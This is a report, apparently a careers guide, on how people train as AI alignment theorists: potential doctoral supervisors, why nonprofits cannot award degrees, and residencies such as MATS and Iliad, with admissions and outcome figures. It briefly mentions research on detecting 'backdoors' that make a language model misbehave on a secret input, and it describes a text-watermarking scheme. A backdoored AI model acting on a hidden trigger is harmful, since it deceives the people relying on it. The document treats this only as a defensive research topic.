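Alessandro Abate, a professor in Oxford's computer science department, works on formal verification, which means proving that a system will behave as specified. He and his colleague Michael Wooldridge supervised Lewis Hammond and James Fox, who extended causal diagrams to situations with several agents. In a 2021 paper with Everitt, they defined what counts as a self-contained part of such a diagram and used the definition to rule out equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. They also proved when a diagram and the usual game tree describe the same game. The thesis field is again game theory, with some causal modelling. Hammond went on to help run the Cooperative AI Foundation.

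Everitt, who wrote his thesis under Hutter, works at a company and cannot award degrees. He has instead given Oxford students research problems and expertise while Oxford professors supervised their doctorates. A student whose supervisor knows the mathematics but not the alignment problem could look for a similar collaborator.

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts became a doctoral student at the University of Oxford in 2024. His Oxford profile lists his interests as the foundations of intelligence, learning and computation, and four previous research posts, at the University of Melbourne, Cambridge, Berkeley and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks develop during training. Abate is still at Oxford, and applicants should write to him before applying.

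### Melbourne

At the University of Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics, Daniel Murfet worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic, and later on singular learning theory. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe created this branch of statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

Consider a model with two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the error is a² + b², the error is below 0.0001 only inside a tiny circle, which covers about 0.008% of the possible settings. Now suppose that only the product of the parameters matters, as when a signal passes through two weights in succession, and the error is (ab)². About 5.6% of the settings then have an error below 0.0001, roughly 700 times as many. Watanabe's theory describes this difference with a number λ, the learning coefficient. After n observations, a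 Bayesian learner in effect ranks the possible solutions by

n × (error) + λ log n,

and prefers the lowest total. The coefficient λ is 1 for the circle and 1/2 for the product, so a learner may prefer a solution with slightly more error if its λ is small enough. Alignment researchers hope to use λ to detect when a network's internal structure changes during training. Finding λ exactly is a problem about singularities, the points where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp point, which is why an algebraic geometer could supervise the work.

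Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. Farrugia-Roberts specialised in statistical learning theory as a master's student at Melbourne, worked for Timaeus, and then went to Oxford for his doctorate. Others who want to work with Murfet now have to do so at Timaeus or find a university supervisor who will collaborate with him.

### The University of Texas at Austin

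Scott Aaronson's group is the only one of the five that openly invites applications. In 2025 he announced that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, would pay for students and postdoctoral researchers in theoretical computer science motivated by alignment. The grant is $1,650,000 over three years, according to the Good Ventures website. Aaronson already had two doctoral students working on such topics, which include interpreting neural networks and detecting "backdoors" that make a model misbehave when given a secret input. He also wanted the group to advise alignment researchers on problems in theoretical computer science.

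His own work at OpenAI illustrates the style. He designed a watermark for text written by a language model, which normally picks each word at random according to a list of probabilities. In his scheme, a secret key assigns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 to each possible next word i, and the model picks the word with the largest value of rᵢ raised to the power 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the word's probability. If the numbers behave as if random, the model picks each word with exactly its original probability, so readers don't notice the watermark. Somebody with the key can detect it by checking whether the chosen words have suspiciously high numbers. OpenAI never used the scheme, partly because it feared losing customers, but Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar.

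Nobody has yet graduated from the group with a doctorate mainly on alignment. Aaronson lists 16 former doctoral students, who worked mostly on quantum computing and complexity. Eight are now professors, three are postdoctoral researchers, and five work in industry or at a government-funded laboratory. A student who writes a thesis in complexity theory can therefore hope for an ordinary academic career. Leike, Everitt and Oesterheld all took jobs outside universities, so none of them can replace the supervisors who leave.

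As of July 2026, Aaronson was still looking for students, though he warned that admission is extremely competitive. A student who applies in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027, when the grant will have perhaps a year left, and would have to rely on later grants or teaching for most of the degree.

### How many places are there?

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, maintains a public list called *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. In November 2025 it had 58 people sorted by subject, with 11 under interpretability and two under multi-agent alignment, but it has no category for theory. The list is also out of date in places, and still included Murfet months after he had left Melbourne. It omits Aaronson, and one entry gives the Allen Institute for AI, which is not a university.

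A strict rule would count only people who hold a university post, have supervised doctoral students on alignment or AI cooperation, and produced mainly theorems or formal models with them. Conitzer and Abate clearly qualify from the list, and Aaronson makes three. A looser rule would include anyone on the list known for theoretical work in a relevant field, whether or not they have supervised such a thesis. That adds about ten:

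- Michael Wellman and Tom Lenaerts in game theory
- David McAllester, Andreas Krause and Ilija Bogunovic in learning theory
- Victor Veitch in causal inference
- Ben Levinstein in decision theory
- Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Michael Osborne, who have published formal models of how AI systems relate to human goals

One student a year is a reasonable middle figure for how many each supervisor takes. Aaronson's 16 graduates finished between 2012 and 2026, about 1.1 a year, and his eight current students imply about 1.5 a year if each stays five and a half years. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vincent Conitzer* lists eight graduates from 2009 to 2023, about 0.5 a year, though the project's records are incomplete and omit Oesterheld.

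Most of these students will work on topics other than alignment. Aaronson had two doctoral students working on alignment in 2025 and now has eight students in total, which suggests that about a quarter work on alignment.

| Assumptions | Supervisors | New students each per year | All new students | A quarter of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, low intake | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Strict rule, middle intake | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
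| Looser rule, middle intake | 13 | 1 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Looser rule, high intake | 13 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 4.9 |

The estimate therefore ranges from less than one new student a year to about five. The one-quarter share comes from a single group and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is probably too high for people who qualify only under the looser rule, since some of them may have no places for students or no interest in supervising an alignment thesis.

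However, the list omits some supervisors, including Shay Moran, Kosoy's supervisor at the Technion, and the team described on the web page *Our Group*, which lists research on reinforcement learning, game theory and large-scale alignment and names three doctoral students who started in 2023 or 2024. If the list misses as many suitable people as it includes, the upper figure rises to about ten, which would still be very few for a field that needs several kinds of mathematics.

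The number of available supervisors could grow quickly if more professors in established fields took an interest, since many more people can supervise complexity theory or game theory than have ever supervised alignment. A student with a well-defined problem may be able to recruit one of these professors.

### When a supervisor leaves

AI companies and nonprofits recruit from the small group of academics who supervise doctorates in alignment theory. Hutter and Murfet have both left for such jobs. A student who starts in 2027 will need supervision into the 2030s, and their supervisor may leave before they finish.

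A departing supervisor usually keeps an honorary or part-time position until current students finish. When the chemist Ivanhoe Leung moved from Auckland to Melbourne, his group announced that he would remain an honorary academic at Auckland until all his doctoral students there had graduated. Hutter did something similar when he joined DeepMind, about a year after Elliot Catt began his doctorate at ANU in 2018. Catt (2022) still names him as a supervisor in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, together with Joel Veness of DeepMind. Students can also finish while their supervisor is on temporary leave. Four of Aaronson's students graduated in 2023, during the first of his two years at OpenAI.

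If the supervisor moves to another university, the student may be able to follow. Hanrui Zhang, a student of Conitzer's, received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2023, soon after Conitzer arrived from Duke. A student who moves may have to go through admission again, meet different course requirements and, if foreign, get a new visa. Students cannot transfer this way when the supervisor leaves for a company or a nonprofit.

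Otherwise the department has to find a replacement advisor. In the Japanese physics programme that Kikuchi and Nakajima studied, changing advisor did no harm on average, but those students stayed in laboratories with colleagues working on related problems. A student of infra-Bayesianism might be the only person in the department who knows the subject. A learning theorist could still take over a thesis about regret bounds, check the proofs and find examiners. A thesis that makes sense only within one research agenda would probably have to change direction, and a three-year British doctorate may not leave time for that.

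Students can prepare for this by asking for a second supervisor in the established field from the start and publishing at least one result in that field early. They can also ask prospective supervisors whether they expect to take leave or move to industry, and what happened to their earlier students if they have done so before.

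## Why can alignment nonprofits not award doctorates?

Alignment nonprofits can't award doctorates because they lack degree-awarding power, the legal authority to grant degrees, which only a state or national regulator can give. Daniel Murfet can still train people in singular learning theory at Timaeus, for example, but they won't get a doctorate for it. Many universities are nonprofits too, so nonprofit status isn't the obstacle. An organisation needs students, senior academics and money to get degree-awarding power, and the process takes several years.

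An institution that grants degrees usually also needs accreditation, meaning that an approved outside body recognises that the institution and its degrees meet set standards.

### The United States

Each American state decides who may lawfully grant degrees there. Accreditation, which leads other people to take a degree seriously, comes from private organisations, and the federal Department of Education keeps a list of the ones it recognises. According to the University of Illinois Chicago's *UIC Background and Accreditation*, accreditation helps graduates gain admission to other reputable institutions, and governments require it before students can receive public grants and loans.

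California's rules matter most here because MIRI and ARC are both in Berkeley. Under the state law that FindLaw reproduces, an institution offering a degree must either be accredited or have an approved plan to become accredited within five years. According to the Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education's *Accreditation Related Statutes and Regulations*, an unaccredited institution receives provisional approval and may offer no more than two degree programs. Within two years an accreditor must have accepted its completed application, and within five years it must have full accreditation. Every student must initial a notice explaining this before enrolling. If the institution misses a deadline, the state automatically suspends its degree programs, and it must refund its students or arrange for them to finish. It can still run non-degree programs.

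Five years is tight for a school that offers only doctorates, because few of its students would have finished by then and some accreditors want to see graduates before they decide. The bureau can extend the deadline for that reason, by up to five years in total.

Accreditation has three stages: eligibility, candidacy and initial accreditation. *Becoming Accredited* (2026), the guide from the New England accreditor NECHE, warns that the process can take at least five years. At the Higher Learning Commission, a large accreditor based in Chicago, candidacy alone typically lasts four years and can't normally be shorter than two, according to its *Candidacy and Initial Accreditation*. WSCUC, an accreditor based in California, has no fixed timetable, but applicants must meet four standards and 41 criteria. WSCUC's *Revised Guide to How to Become Accredited Now Available* (2026) describes a trial,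 begun in May 2026, of early checks on applicants' finances and on whether they suit WSCUC's mission. WSCUC's *Your Accreditation Journey Starts Here* also requires "a significant focus on higher education". A research group with three or four students would probably have to set up a separate school to qualify.

The fees are modest. These are the charges for 2026–27 in the Higher Learning Commission's *Dues and Fees Schedule*:

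| Stage | Fees |
|---|---|
| Eligibility: application, interview, letter of intent and filing | $24,650 |
| Entering candidacy: letter of intent and evaluation | $15,450 |
| Evaluation during candidacy | $4,200 |
| Final evaluation for accreditation | $8,400 |
| Total | $52,700 |

The institution also pays the reviewers' travel costs and honoraria, and member institutions owe annual dues of $5,750 plus 65 cents for each full-time student. An alignment nonprofit could probably raise that much, but it would find it harder to pay professors and students through the years before accreditation, which it might not get.

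### England

In the UK it is an offence to offer degrees without recognised authority. England's regulator, the Office for Students, has much stricter rules for new doctoral institutions than California does.

According to the Office for Students' *Securing student success*, an organisation must register before it can apply for any degree-awarding power. A newcomer can get probationary powers, but only for taught degrees. To award doctorates, an organisation needs three consecutive years' experience of delivering courses at that level, and it must hold full powers for taught degrees or apply for them at the same time. The regulator also considers the views of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body. A successful applicant gets the power for three years, and it may become permanent after a review.

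The hardest condition, in an annex to the same rules, is that before applying, an organisation must already have produced more than 30 doctorates in partnership with UK universities that award the degrees. Most of those graduates must come from outside its own academic staff, and its completion rates must be normal for the sector. The annex also normally requires at least half of the staff to be active in a learned society or similar body, at least a third to have recent research experience at other institutions (external examining counts), and at least a third to have recent achievements of national or international standing.

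If a nonprofit found a partner university, took five new doctoral students every year, and all of them finished in four years, its 31st student would graduate at the end of the tenth year. Five a year is also roughly the previous section's upper estimate for new alignment theory students at all the listed supervisors' universities combined.

In *Degree awarding powers* (April 2026), the Office for Students estimated that it would start work on a new application 12 to 18 months after receiving it, and that full powers would then take about another 18 months. That brings the total in this example to about 13 years. The regulator had stopped assessing applications between December 2024 and August 2025 while it dealt with universities' financial difficulties. GuildHE (2023), which represents smaller and specialist institutions, had already complained that research degree powers and doctoral students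 did not fit clearly within the remit of either the Office for Students or UKRI.

English fees are higher than American ones but still small compared with the cost of running a school. Applicants for registration pay a flat £28,463 for a quality assessment. The Department for Education's *Office for Students’ fee charging model* (2026) puts the real cost of registering a newcomer at £68,000 to £105,000 and proposes charging applicants for all of it. Applicants pay separately for the assessment for degree-awarding power, even if they fail. The Office for Students' *Payment of fees for quality and standards assessments* (2023) explains that this fee covers the regulator's staff hours and any outside costs. The Department proposes adding £4,000 to £15,000 for stages that are now free.

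Under the English rules, an institute working towards 30 doctorates must work with a university that admits the students, examines them and awards the degrees. A nonprofit could enter such a partnership and never apply for its own degree-awarding powers, which would be easier. Its students would earn real doctorates from the start, though the university would have the final say on admissions and on who may supervise.

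### Two independent institutes

The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, or TTIC, is a small graduate school for computer science. It began as a plan by a university in Nagoya, Japan, to create a school about the size of a single department in the United States. In 2000 a visiting team recommended putting it beside the University of Chicago. TTIC's own history gives the main dates:

- 2002: Illinois approved the new institute, and it signed a detailed agreement with the University of Chicago.
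- August 2003: Illinois gave it the power to award master's degrees and PhDs in computer science.
- September 2004: the first three doctoral students started.
- September 2009: it awarded its first PhD.
- October 2009: the Higher Learning Commission accredited it.

TTIC awarded that first PhD when it had permission from the state but no accreditation. It could not have done so in England, where an institution needs more than 30 doctorates before it can get the power to award its own.

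The new institute relied heavily on the neighbouring University of Chicago. Six of the university's computer scientists guided the first appointments, and students at each institution could take courses at the other. The first two professors, Stephen Smale and David McAllester, were already eminent. Smale had won the Fields Medal, and McAllester is one of the learning theorists on 80,000 Hours' list of potential alignment supervisors. The institute still has only about a dozen permanent faculty, so an institution doesn't have to be large to award doctorates.

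A nonprofit seems to need a rich founder to award doctorates. Gifts and pledges to TTIC total about $270 million, all from Toyota Motor and the university in Nagoya. About $192 million is permanently restricted, which normally means that the institute must keep the capital and spend only the returns. At a typical spending rate of 4%, that would provide about $7.7 million a year, 14 times the annual value of the grant that supports alignment work in Scott Aaronson's group. No alignment theory nonprofit is known to have an endowment close to this size. Most depend on donations and on grants that last a few years, which is less time than a doctorate takes.

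TTIC reports good results for its students. Of those who enrolled between 2015 and May 2026, 89% had graduated or were still studying, and 93% of its recent graduates who wanted a job had one within a year. All 30 students who have left candidacy since 2014 finished the PhD. (A student enters candidacy after passing the courses and qualifying examination and finding a thesis advisor. It has nothing to do with an institution's candidacy for accreditation.)

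The count of 30 leaves out students who dropped out before reaching candidacy. In older figures covering 2011 to March 2023, 50 of 63 TTIC students reached candidacy, and 18 of the 19 who had since left candidacy had finished their doctorates. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that about 75% of new students eventually graduate. That is well above the national average of 47.5% in mathematics, though the numbers are small and the subject is different. Students can evidently complete a doctorate at a small independent institute, at least when it has secure funding and a large university next door.

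RAND is closer to what an alignment nonprofit might become, because it was a research organisation before it was a school. It studies public policy, mostly for government clients, and employs well over a thousand people. WSCUC's *RAND School of Public Policy* records that the school started its doctorate in policy analysis in 1970, became a candidate for accreditation in 1972 and gained accreditation in 1975. The school has its own dean and board. It now has the equivalent of 203 full-time graduate students, including those on several master's programs it has added since 1999. By comparison, if universities take on five new students a year in alignment theory, fewer than 30 are enrolled at any one time.

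RAND's students earn their fellowships by working part-time in its research teams, according to The Conversation's *Pardee RAND Graduate School*, which uses the school's former name. An alignment nonprofit could try the same thing, since its researchers also have more problems than they can work on. But RAND's clients pay for the projects, and few clients would pay for a theorem about tiling, so donors would have to cover the students' pay as well as the teaching.

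The experience of the two institutes suggests that fees and paperwork are the smaller part of the barrier. Each had a wealthy backer or a steady income, and each took five or six years to go from its first authority or first students to accreditation. An alignment nonprofit would also have to find senior academics, who are already scarce.

### What participants go without

The most obvious loss is the credential. A residency can provide a reference and perhaps a paper, but not a degree that employers and universities already know how to interpret.

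Foreign participants in a nonprofit's program may have trouble getting into the country. Universities can support applications for student visas that last several years. In England, an organisation must register with the Office for Students before it can apply to the Home Office for a licence to recruit international students, according to the Office for Students' *Guide to funding 2026-27*. American schools need separate federal certification. Iliad, a nonprofit that runs alignment programs for mathematicians in London and Berkeley, has no such arrangement. When someone from outside the UK asked about visa sponsorship under the program announcement by Udell and colleagues, Iliad replied that it could not offer visas or legal advice. It had written letters of invitation in the past, which could help at the border but did not guarantee entry. A nonprofit may be able to employ a foreign researcher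 on a work visa, but the newcomers who most need training are the least likely to qualify for such a job.

Alignment nonprofits also can't use most public funding for students. British research councils give doctoral training money to universities, which spend it on fees and living costs. In the United States, TTIC's students have won National Science Foundation graduate fellowships, but people on a residency can't, because the fellowships require enrolment in a graduate degree.

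In England, access to public grants and the visa system depends on registration, and an organisation can register without degree-awarding power. A nonprofit that taught students for a partner university's degree might therefore gain access to both without waiting for 30 graduates.

An alignment nonprofit doesn't have to have its residents' work independently examined, whereas the Office for Students expects institutions that award degrees to use outside examiners scrupulously and respond to their reports. A residency usually ends with a talk or written report, and the mentor who chose the problem may be the only expert who reads it closely. Independent examination matters more in alignment theory than in most subjects. If only one group works on a problem, its members may share a mistaken assumption, and a journal in another field may never review the work. A nonprofit can invite outside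 criticism, but it doesn't have to consider it.

Doctoral students also have more protection if they fall out with their supervisor. English institutions with degree-awarding power must have fair and timely procedures for complaints and academic appeals. The UK's *Advice and Guidance Research Degrees*, whose principles are voluntary, recommends clear responsibilities and regular progress reviews, which give students a chance to raise problems early. In Illinois, TTIC's students can take a complaint to the state's Board of Higher Education. Someone on a residency relies on their contract, the organisation's policies and, if they count as an employee, employment law. Complaining is also risky in a small field, where the mentor may be the only person who can write a convincing reference.

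A doctoral student needs a procedure much more than someone in a ten-week residency does, because the student has years at stake.

### What nonprofits gain

An organisation without a degree program can act quickly. Applications for Iliad's programs between August and November 2026 closed five to seven weeks before each program began. TTIC planned for several years before it gained the power to award degrees, then took another year to admit its first three students. If researchers at a nonprofit find a promising new problem in January, they could have people working on it by spring.

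This speed is hard on foreign applicants. Iliad promises decisions within two weeks of the deadline, so someone accepted for its November program might have had only three weeks to arrange travel and permission to enter the country.

Nonprofits can also choose mentors for what they know. Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda but is still a doctoral student, so most universities would not let her be a main supervisor. Under English rules, staff who supervise doctorates are expected to be experienced researchers who examine theses and have the respect of their academic peers. These criteria are sensible in an established subject, but they can exclude the person who invented a niche theory.

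Alignment nonprofits can also change direction more easily. They can drop a whole agenda and recruit for another, while an American institution that wants to add a new kind of program may need its accreditor's approval. The Higher Learning Commission charges $1,150 for a review on paper and $4,200 plus expenses for one that involves a visit. The difference is smaller for an individual, because regulators approve degree programs and leave the choice of thesis to the student and the department. A computer science student at TTIC can move from learning theory to debate without approval from the Illinois government, as long as an advisor agrees.

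Finally, a nonprofit avoids a great deal of administration by not awarding doctorates. The Office for Students expects an institution with its own degree-awarding powers to train external examiners, approve programmes, keep student records, issue transcripts and handle appeals. In a group of five researchers, one could easily spend half the week on this.

A nonprofit could easily copy some of the protections without a regulator's approval. For example, it could ask an outside mathematician to read each participant's final report, or name someone other than the mentor to hear complaints. But only a government can grant a student visa.

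## What do residencies and mentorship programs offer theorists?

Residencies and mentorship programs pay theorists to work on alignment full-time, usually under a mentor for one to three months. They rarely require a degree, but most research positions are meant for people who can already do original mathematics.

Three organisations run the main programs. Iliad offers taught courses and research fellowships for mathematicians. MATS is much larger and covers every kind of AI safety work. Its *Summer 2026* describes a plan to match 120 fellows with 100 mentors that summer. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), formerly PIBBSS, runs the PIBBSS fellowship, which pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors.

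| Program in 2026 | Length | Pay | Background wanted | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS × Iliad residency | 6 weeks | $6,000–15,000 in total | Doctoral students, postdocs or equivalent | Research proposal |
| Iliad Intensive | 4 weeks (3 in August) | $5,000 in total | Usually a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science | None (taught course) |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11–14 weeks | $6,000 a month in the September cohort | Doctoral students, postdocs or equivalent | Research proposal |
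| MATS theory track, summer | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | Evidence of hard formal work | Paper, report or formal result |
| PIBBSS summer fellowship | 3 months | $4,000 a month | Research experience in another field | Research project |

Iliad participants have to cover travel and housing out of what the program pays them. MATS provides housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing on top of the stipend. PrincInt also helps with housing.

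### Iliad's programs

PIBBSS and Iliad ran a six-week residency in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026. PIBBSS listed 35 topics, including debate, tiling and the heuristic arguments that ARC studies, and residents could also propose their own. Each resident was to finish with a detailed research proposal, and Iliad would then help them apply for 6 to 24 months of funding from donors or the AI Security Institute.

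Six weeks is a short time to learn a new field and find a problem in it. Iliad has since replaced the residency with two programs, the Intensive for teaching and the Fellowship for research. Udell and colleagues say that three months should give fellows enough time to produce substantial results, and that doing well in the Intensive can lead to a place on the Fellowship.

The Intensive runs from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays for four weeks. Iliad counts about six and a half hours of learning a day, or roughly 130 hours in total. Students attend lectures, read and discuss papers, and work through mathematical and coding exercises. In April 2026, they studied a new subject every day for 20 days. The materials Iliad later released cover most of the theory in the earlier sections, including AIXI, singular learning theory, logical induction, tiling and debate.

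On the reinforcement learning day, students could choose between writing code and proving the main theorems. One of these is the Bellman equation, which makes the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step, has a 10% chance of breaking down for good after each one, and each step's reward counts for 90% of the one before. Its value V then satisfies

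V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V,

so V is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. With many possible situations there is one such equation for each, and linear algebra solves them all together. A trained mathematician can learn this in a morning, which is how the course gets through so much.

Teaching each subject in one day can also leave out important qualifications. The materials include a well-known argument about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader could lead it through these swaps repeatedly, charging a little each time. According to the materials, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximising a utility function. A reader objected, and the objection was accepted in a reply. An agent may have gaps in its preferences, so that it neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. It can still avoid the losses by never accepting anything worse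 than an option it has already turned down, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

### Thirteen weeks in London

The September cohort of the Iliad Fellowship worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, from 7 September to 4 December 2026. According to Udell and colleagues, fellows could drop in on the Intensive's lectures. The Intensive ran twice, in weeks 1 to 4 and weeks 9 to 12 of the fellowship.

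This example follows an imaginary fellow through the real timetable, because no fellow seems to have published a diary. It assumes that the September course followed the order of the April materials. The fellow has just finished a doctorate in algebraic geometry and wants to work on singular learning theory. In that theory, the learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the share of parameter settings with an error below a given threshold shrinks as the threshold falls.

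- Week 1: She attends the introductory lectures on alignment and meets her mentor. They agree that she will study a signal passing through a chain of k weights, where the error is the square of the weights' product.
- Week 2: After the lecture on singular learning theory, she calculates the share of settings with an error below 0.0001. It is 1% for one weight, 5.6% for two and 16% for three. She guesses that λ falls as the chain gets longer.
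- Week 3: She proves herself wrong. For a small error ε, the share is roughly a constant times √ε × (log 1/ε)ᵏ⁻¹. The coefficient λ is the power of ε, which is 1/2 however long the chain is.
- Week 4: Her mentor tells her that this is a textbook result. She goes to the lectures on debate and backdoors while she thinks about what to do next.
- Weeks 5 and 6: She turns to the logarithms. Because of them, the total that a Bayesian learner tries to minimise is n × (error) + ½ log n − (k − 1) log log n, plus a constant. With a million observations and three weights, the second term is 6.9 and the third is 5.3. Anyone who estimates λ from this total and forgets the third term will get a value far below 1/2.
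- Weeks 7 and 8: She finds a way round this. Write T(n) for the total without its error term. Then T(n⁴) − 2T(n²) + T(n) equals λ log n, because the constants and the log log terms cancel.
- Weeks 9 and 10: She simulates some data and finds that random variation swamps the answer at practical sample sizes. Reducing that variation is an open problem, and she has a partial result to start from.
- Weeks 11 and 12: She writes a proposal that explains the problem, gives her calculations, and sets out a year's work on small trained networks. She tries it out on students from the November Intensive.
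- Week 13: She revises the proposal, and Iliad helps her choose funders.

A real fellow might get further or abandon the topic in week 4, but would also be working towards a proposal. *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026) describes a proposal as the program's intended end product. The imaginary fellow has received $18,000 and will earn nothing more from the work unless a funder accepts her plan.

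Iliad (2026) added three more cohorts, starting in October, November and December, with a choice of London or the San Francisco Bay Area. It reasoned that new people should enter the field as soon as possible because little time may remain before very powerful AI arrives.

### MATS and the Alignment Research Center

MATS recruits for its theory track from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. It gives more weight to an applicant's ability to do hard formal work, preferably shown in writing, than to their field. Fellows should finish with a paper, a report or a formal result, although MATS expects many to keep refining theoretical work after the program ends.

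Fellows work 40 hours a week, including at least one hour with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

Within the track, applicants choose "streams", each led by a mentor or research group. Abram Demski, who works on tiling, offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting and a two-hour group meeting every week, about 36 hours over the summer. He tells applicants that their suitability is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Someone who lacks either may struggle, because philosophical skill helps in seeing which theorems would be useful and mathematical skill helps in proving them. Demski and each fellow try to settle on a topic by the second week.

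Fellows in ARC's stream work in its Berkeley office. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three, and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Most work on several projects. People can also apply directly to ARC for a ten-week visit at any time of year. In 2025, Aaronson advertised these visits for graduate students and postdocs with a background in theoretical computer science or machine learning. A doctoral student could fit one into a summer without leaving university.

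MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months after the main program, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. MATS is also easier for foreigners to attend than Iliad because it can arrange J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley, though it offers no visa support in London.

MATS opened a third annual program in autumn 2026. It lasted ten weeks, and MATS paid participants $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. Theorists will rarely need that much computing unless they also run experiments.

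### Kosoy's mentorship and smaller programs

Vanessa Kosoy has mentored people in her learning-theoretic agenda through MATS and, in summer 2026, through the PIBBSS fellowship. Her requirements are stricter than most programs'. Applicants need a strong mathematical background and must have proved non-trivial theorems of their own, and she prefers people who have already written an academic paper. She does not require a degree, though her typical applicant is a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science.

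Kosoy's fellows study her research agenda from a reading list and recorded lectures, then choose a project from a list she provides. They usually write a fuller or more rigorous account of an idea that exists only in outline, sometimes proving basic results that later work will need. The project list saves them weeks of looking for a problem but gives them less practice in choosing one. Exceptional fellows may then get a paid research post at her nonprofit, CORAL, if it has the money.

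Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, ran a ten-week fellowship in 2026 for people ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics. It paid promising applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours on a project proposal before deciding, so both sides could see whether they worked well together. Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs a mentorship program for students and early-career researchers. It invited Oxford mathematicians to apply for projects, including one on category theory and formal models of agents.

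### Who gets in

The Intensive was fairly easy to enter at first. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026. It told someone self-taught in linear algebra and real analysis that this background would probably have been enough, but that later rounds might be harder.

MATS is far more selective and publishes more detail about its applicants. MATS (2026), an analysis of its admissions dated 10 May, names no author and is hosted outside MATS's own domain. But it is almost certainly MATS's own work, because it uses applicants' files and mentors' evaluations to plan the next intake. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* also credits someone called Sanyu with noticing a fault in the application form, and according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, Rajakumar is the program manager who runs the application process.

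For summer 2026, a language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest. Mentors then ranked the survivors who applied to them. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers:

| Stage | Chose theory | Chose empirical work |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,592 |
| Reached the mentors | 229 | 638 |
| On at least one mentor's ranked list | 75 | 147 |
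| Received an offer | 36 | 107 |

About 5.2% of the people who chose theory received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who chose empirical work. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Applicants could choose several tracks, so many people appear in both columns. The two columns add up to 143, but MATS made only 126 offers, so at least 17 of the 36 successful theory applicants must also have chosen empirical work. Some of them may have received their offer from an empirical mentor, so the number of people who went on to work on theory could be well below 36.

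At MATS, a third of the applicants interested in theory who reached the mentors got onto a ranked list, compared with 23% of those interested in empirical work. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical applicants. The other 39 theory applicants made up more than half of the 63 people on the waiting list. A shortage of places with theory mentors would explain this, although MATS does not give a reason.

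The written application to MATS is a poor guide to how well someone will do. In three earlier cohorts, it accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. MATS could only check this for people it had admitted, who differ less from one another than applicants do, so the application may be a better guide across all applicants.

### What alumni did next

In early 2024, MATS surveyed all alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. MATS reported that 49% of them had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. About two-thirds had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong. Respondents valued the other participants slightly more than their mentors. One respondent complained that writing the research proposal and preparing a talk had taken a lot of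 time away from research. Another was trying to turn an idea from the program into a PhD project.

These figures could be far off for alumni as a whole. If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, about 85 alumni did not reply. Roughly 56 respondents were working on alignment, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the share was probably lower than the 78% among respondents.

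A second survey of MATS alumni, in 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS had trained more than 450 people by about that time, so perhaps a quarter replied, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. Of the 106 respondents from the fourth program onwards, 68 (64%) had published something since MATS. In the newest cohort, which had had little time to publish, only 33% had. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

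The job figures from the 2025 survey are unusable because the table implies that about 95% of respondents worked for AI safety organisations, while the accompanying summary gives 50–80%. MATS's advertisements give a clearer figure, with about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security. In an advertisement for an earlier program, this figure covered only people who had finished before 2025. The summer 2026 advertisement omitted that restriction, so it appeared to include people who had only just finished.

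None of these surveys separates theorists from everyone else. Theorists may well do worse, because most AI safety jobs are for experimental researchers, or better, because many can return to a university post. The only outcome specific to theory is Kosoy's report, in *Agent foundations track in MATS*, that one of her fellows from winter 2022 later held a long-term position working on her agenda. Iliad does not seem to have published outcomes for its first cohorts, and the September fellows finished only on 4 December 2026.

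Mentors' opinions give some idea of the quality of the work. In PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship, six of the eight mentors who answered rated the results at least 7 out of 10. These ratings may be generous because mentors choose their fellows and often their projects. Also, most PIBBSS fellows were not pure theorists.

Even a complete survey would have the same selection effect as comparisons of people with and without doctorates. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might have found another way into alignment. Of the respondents who had published, 78% thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines two very different degrees of confidence, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

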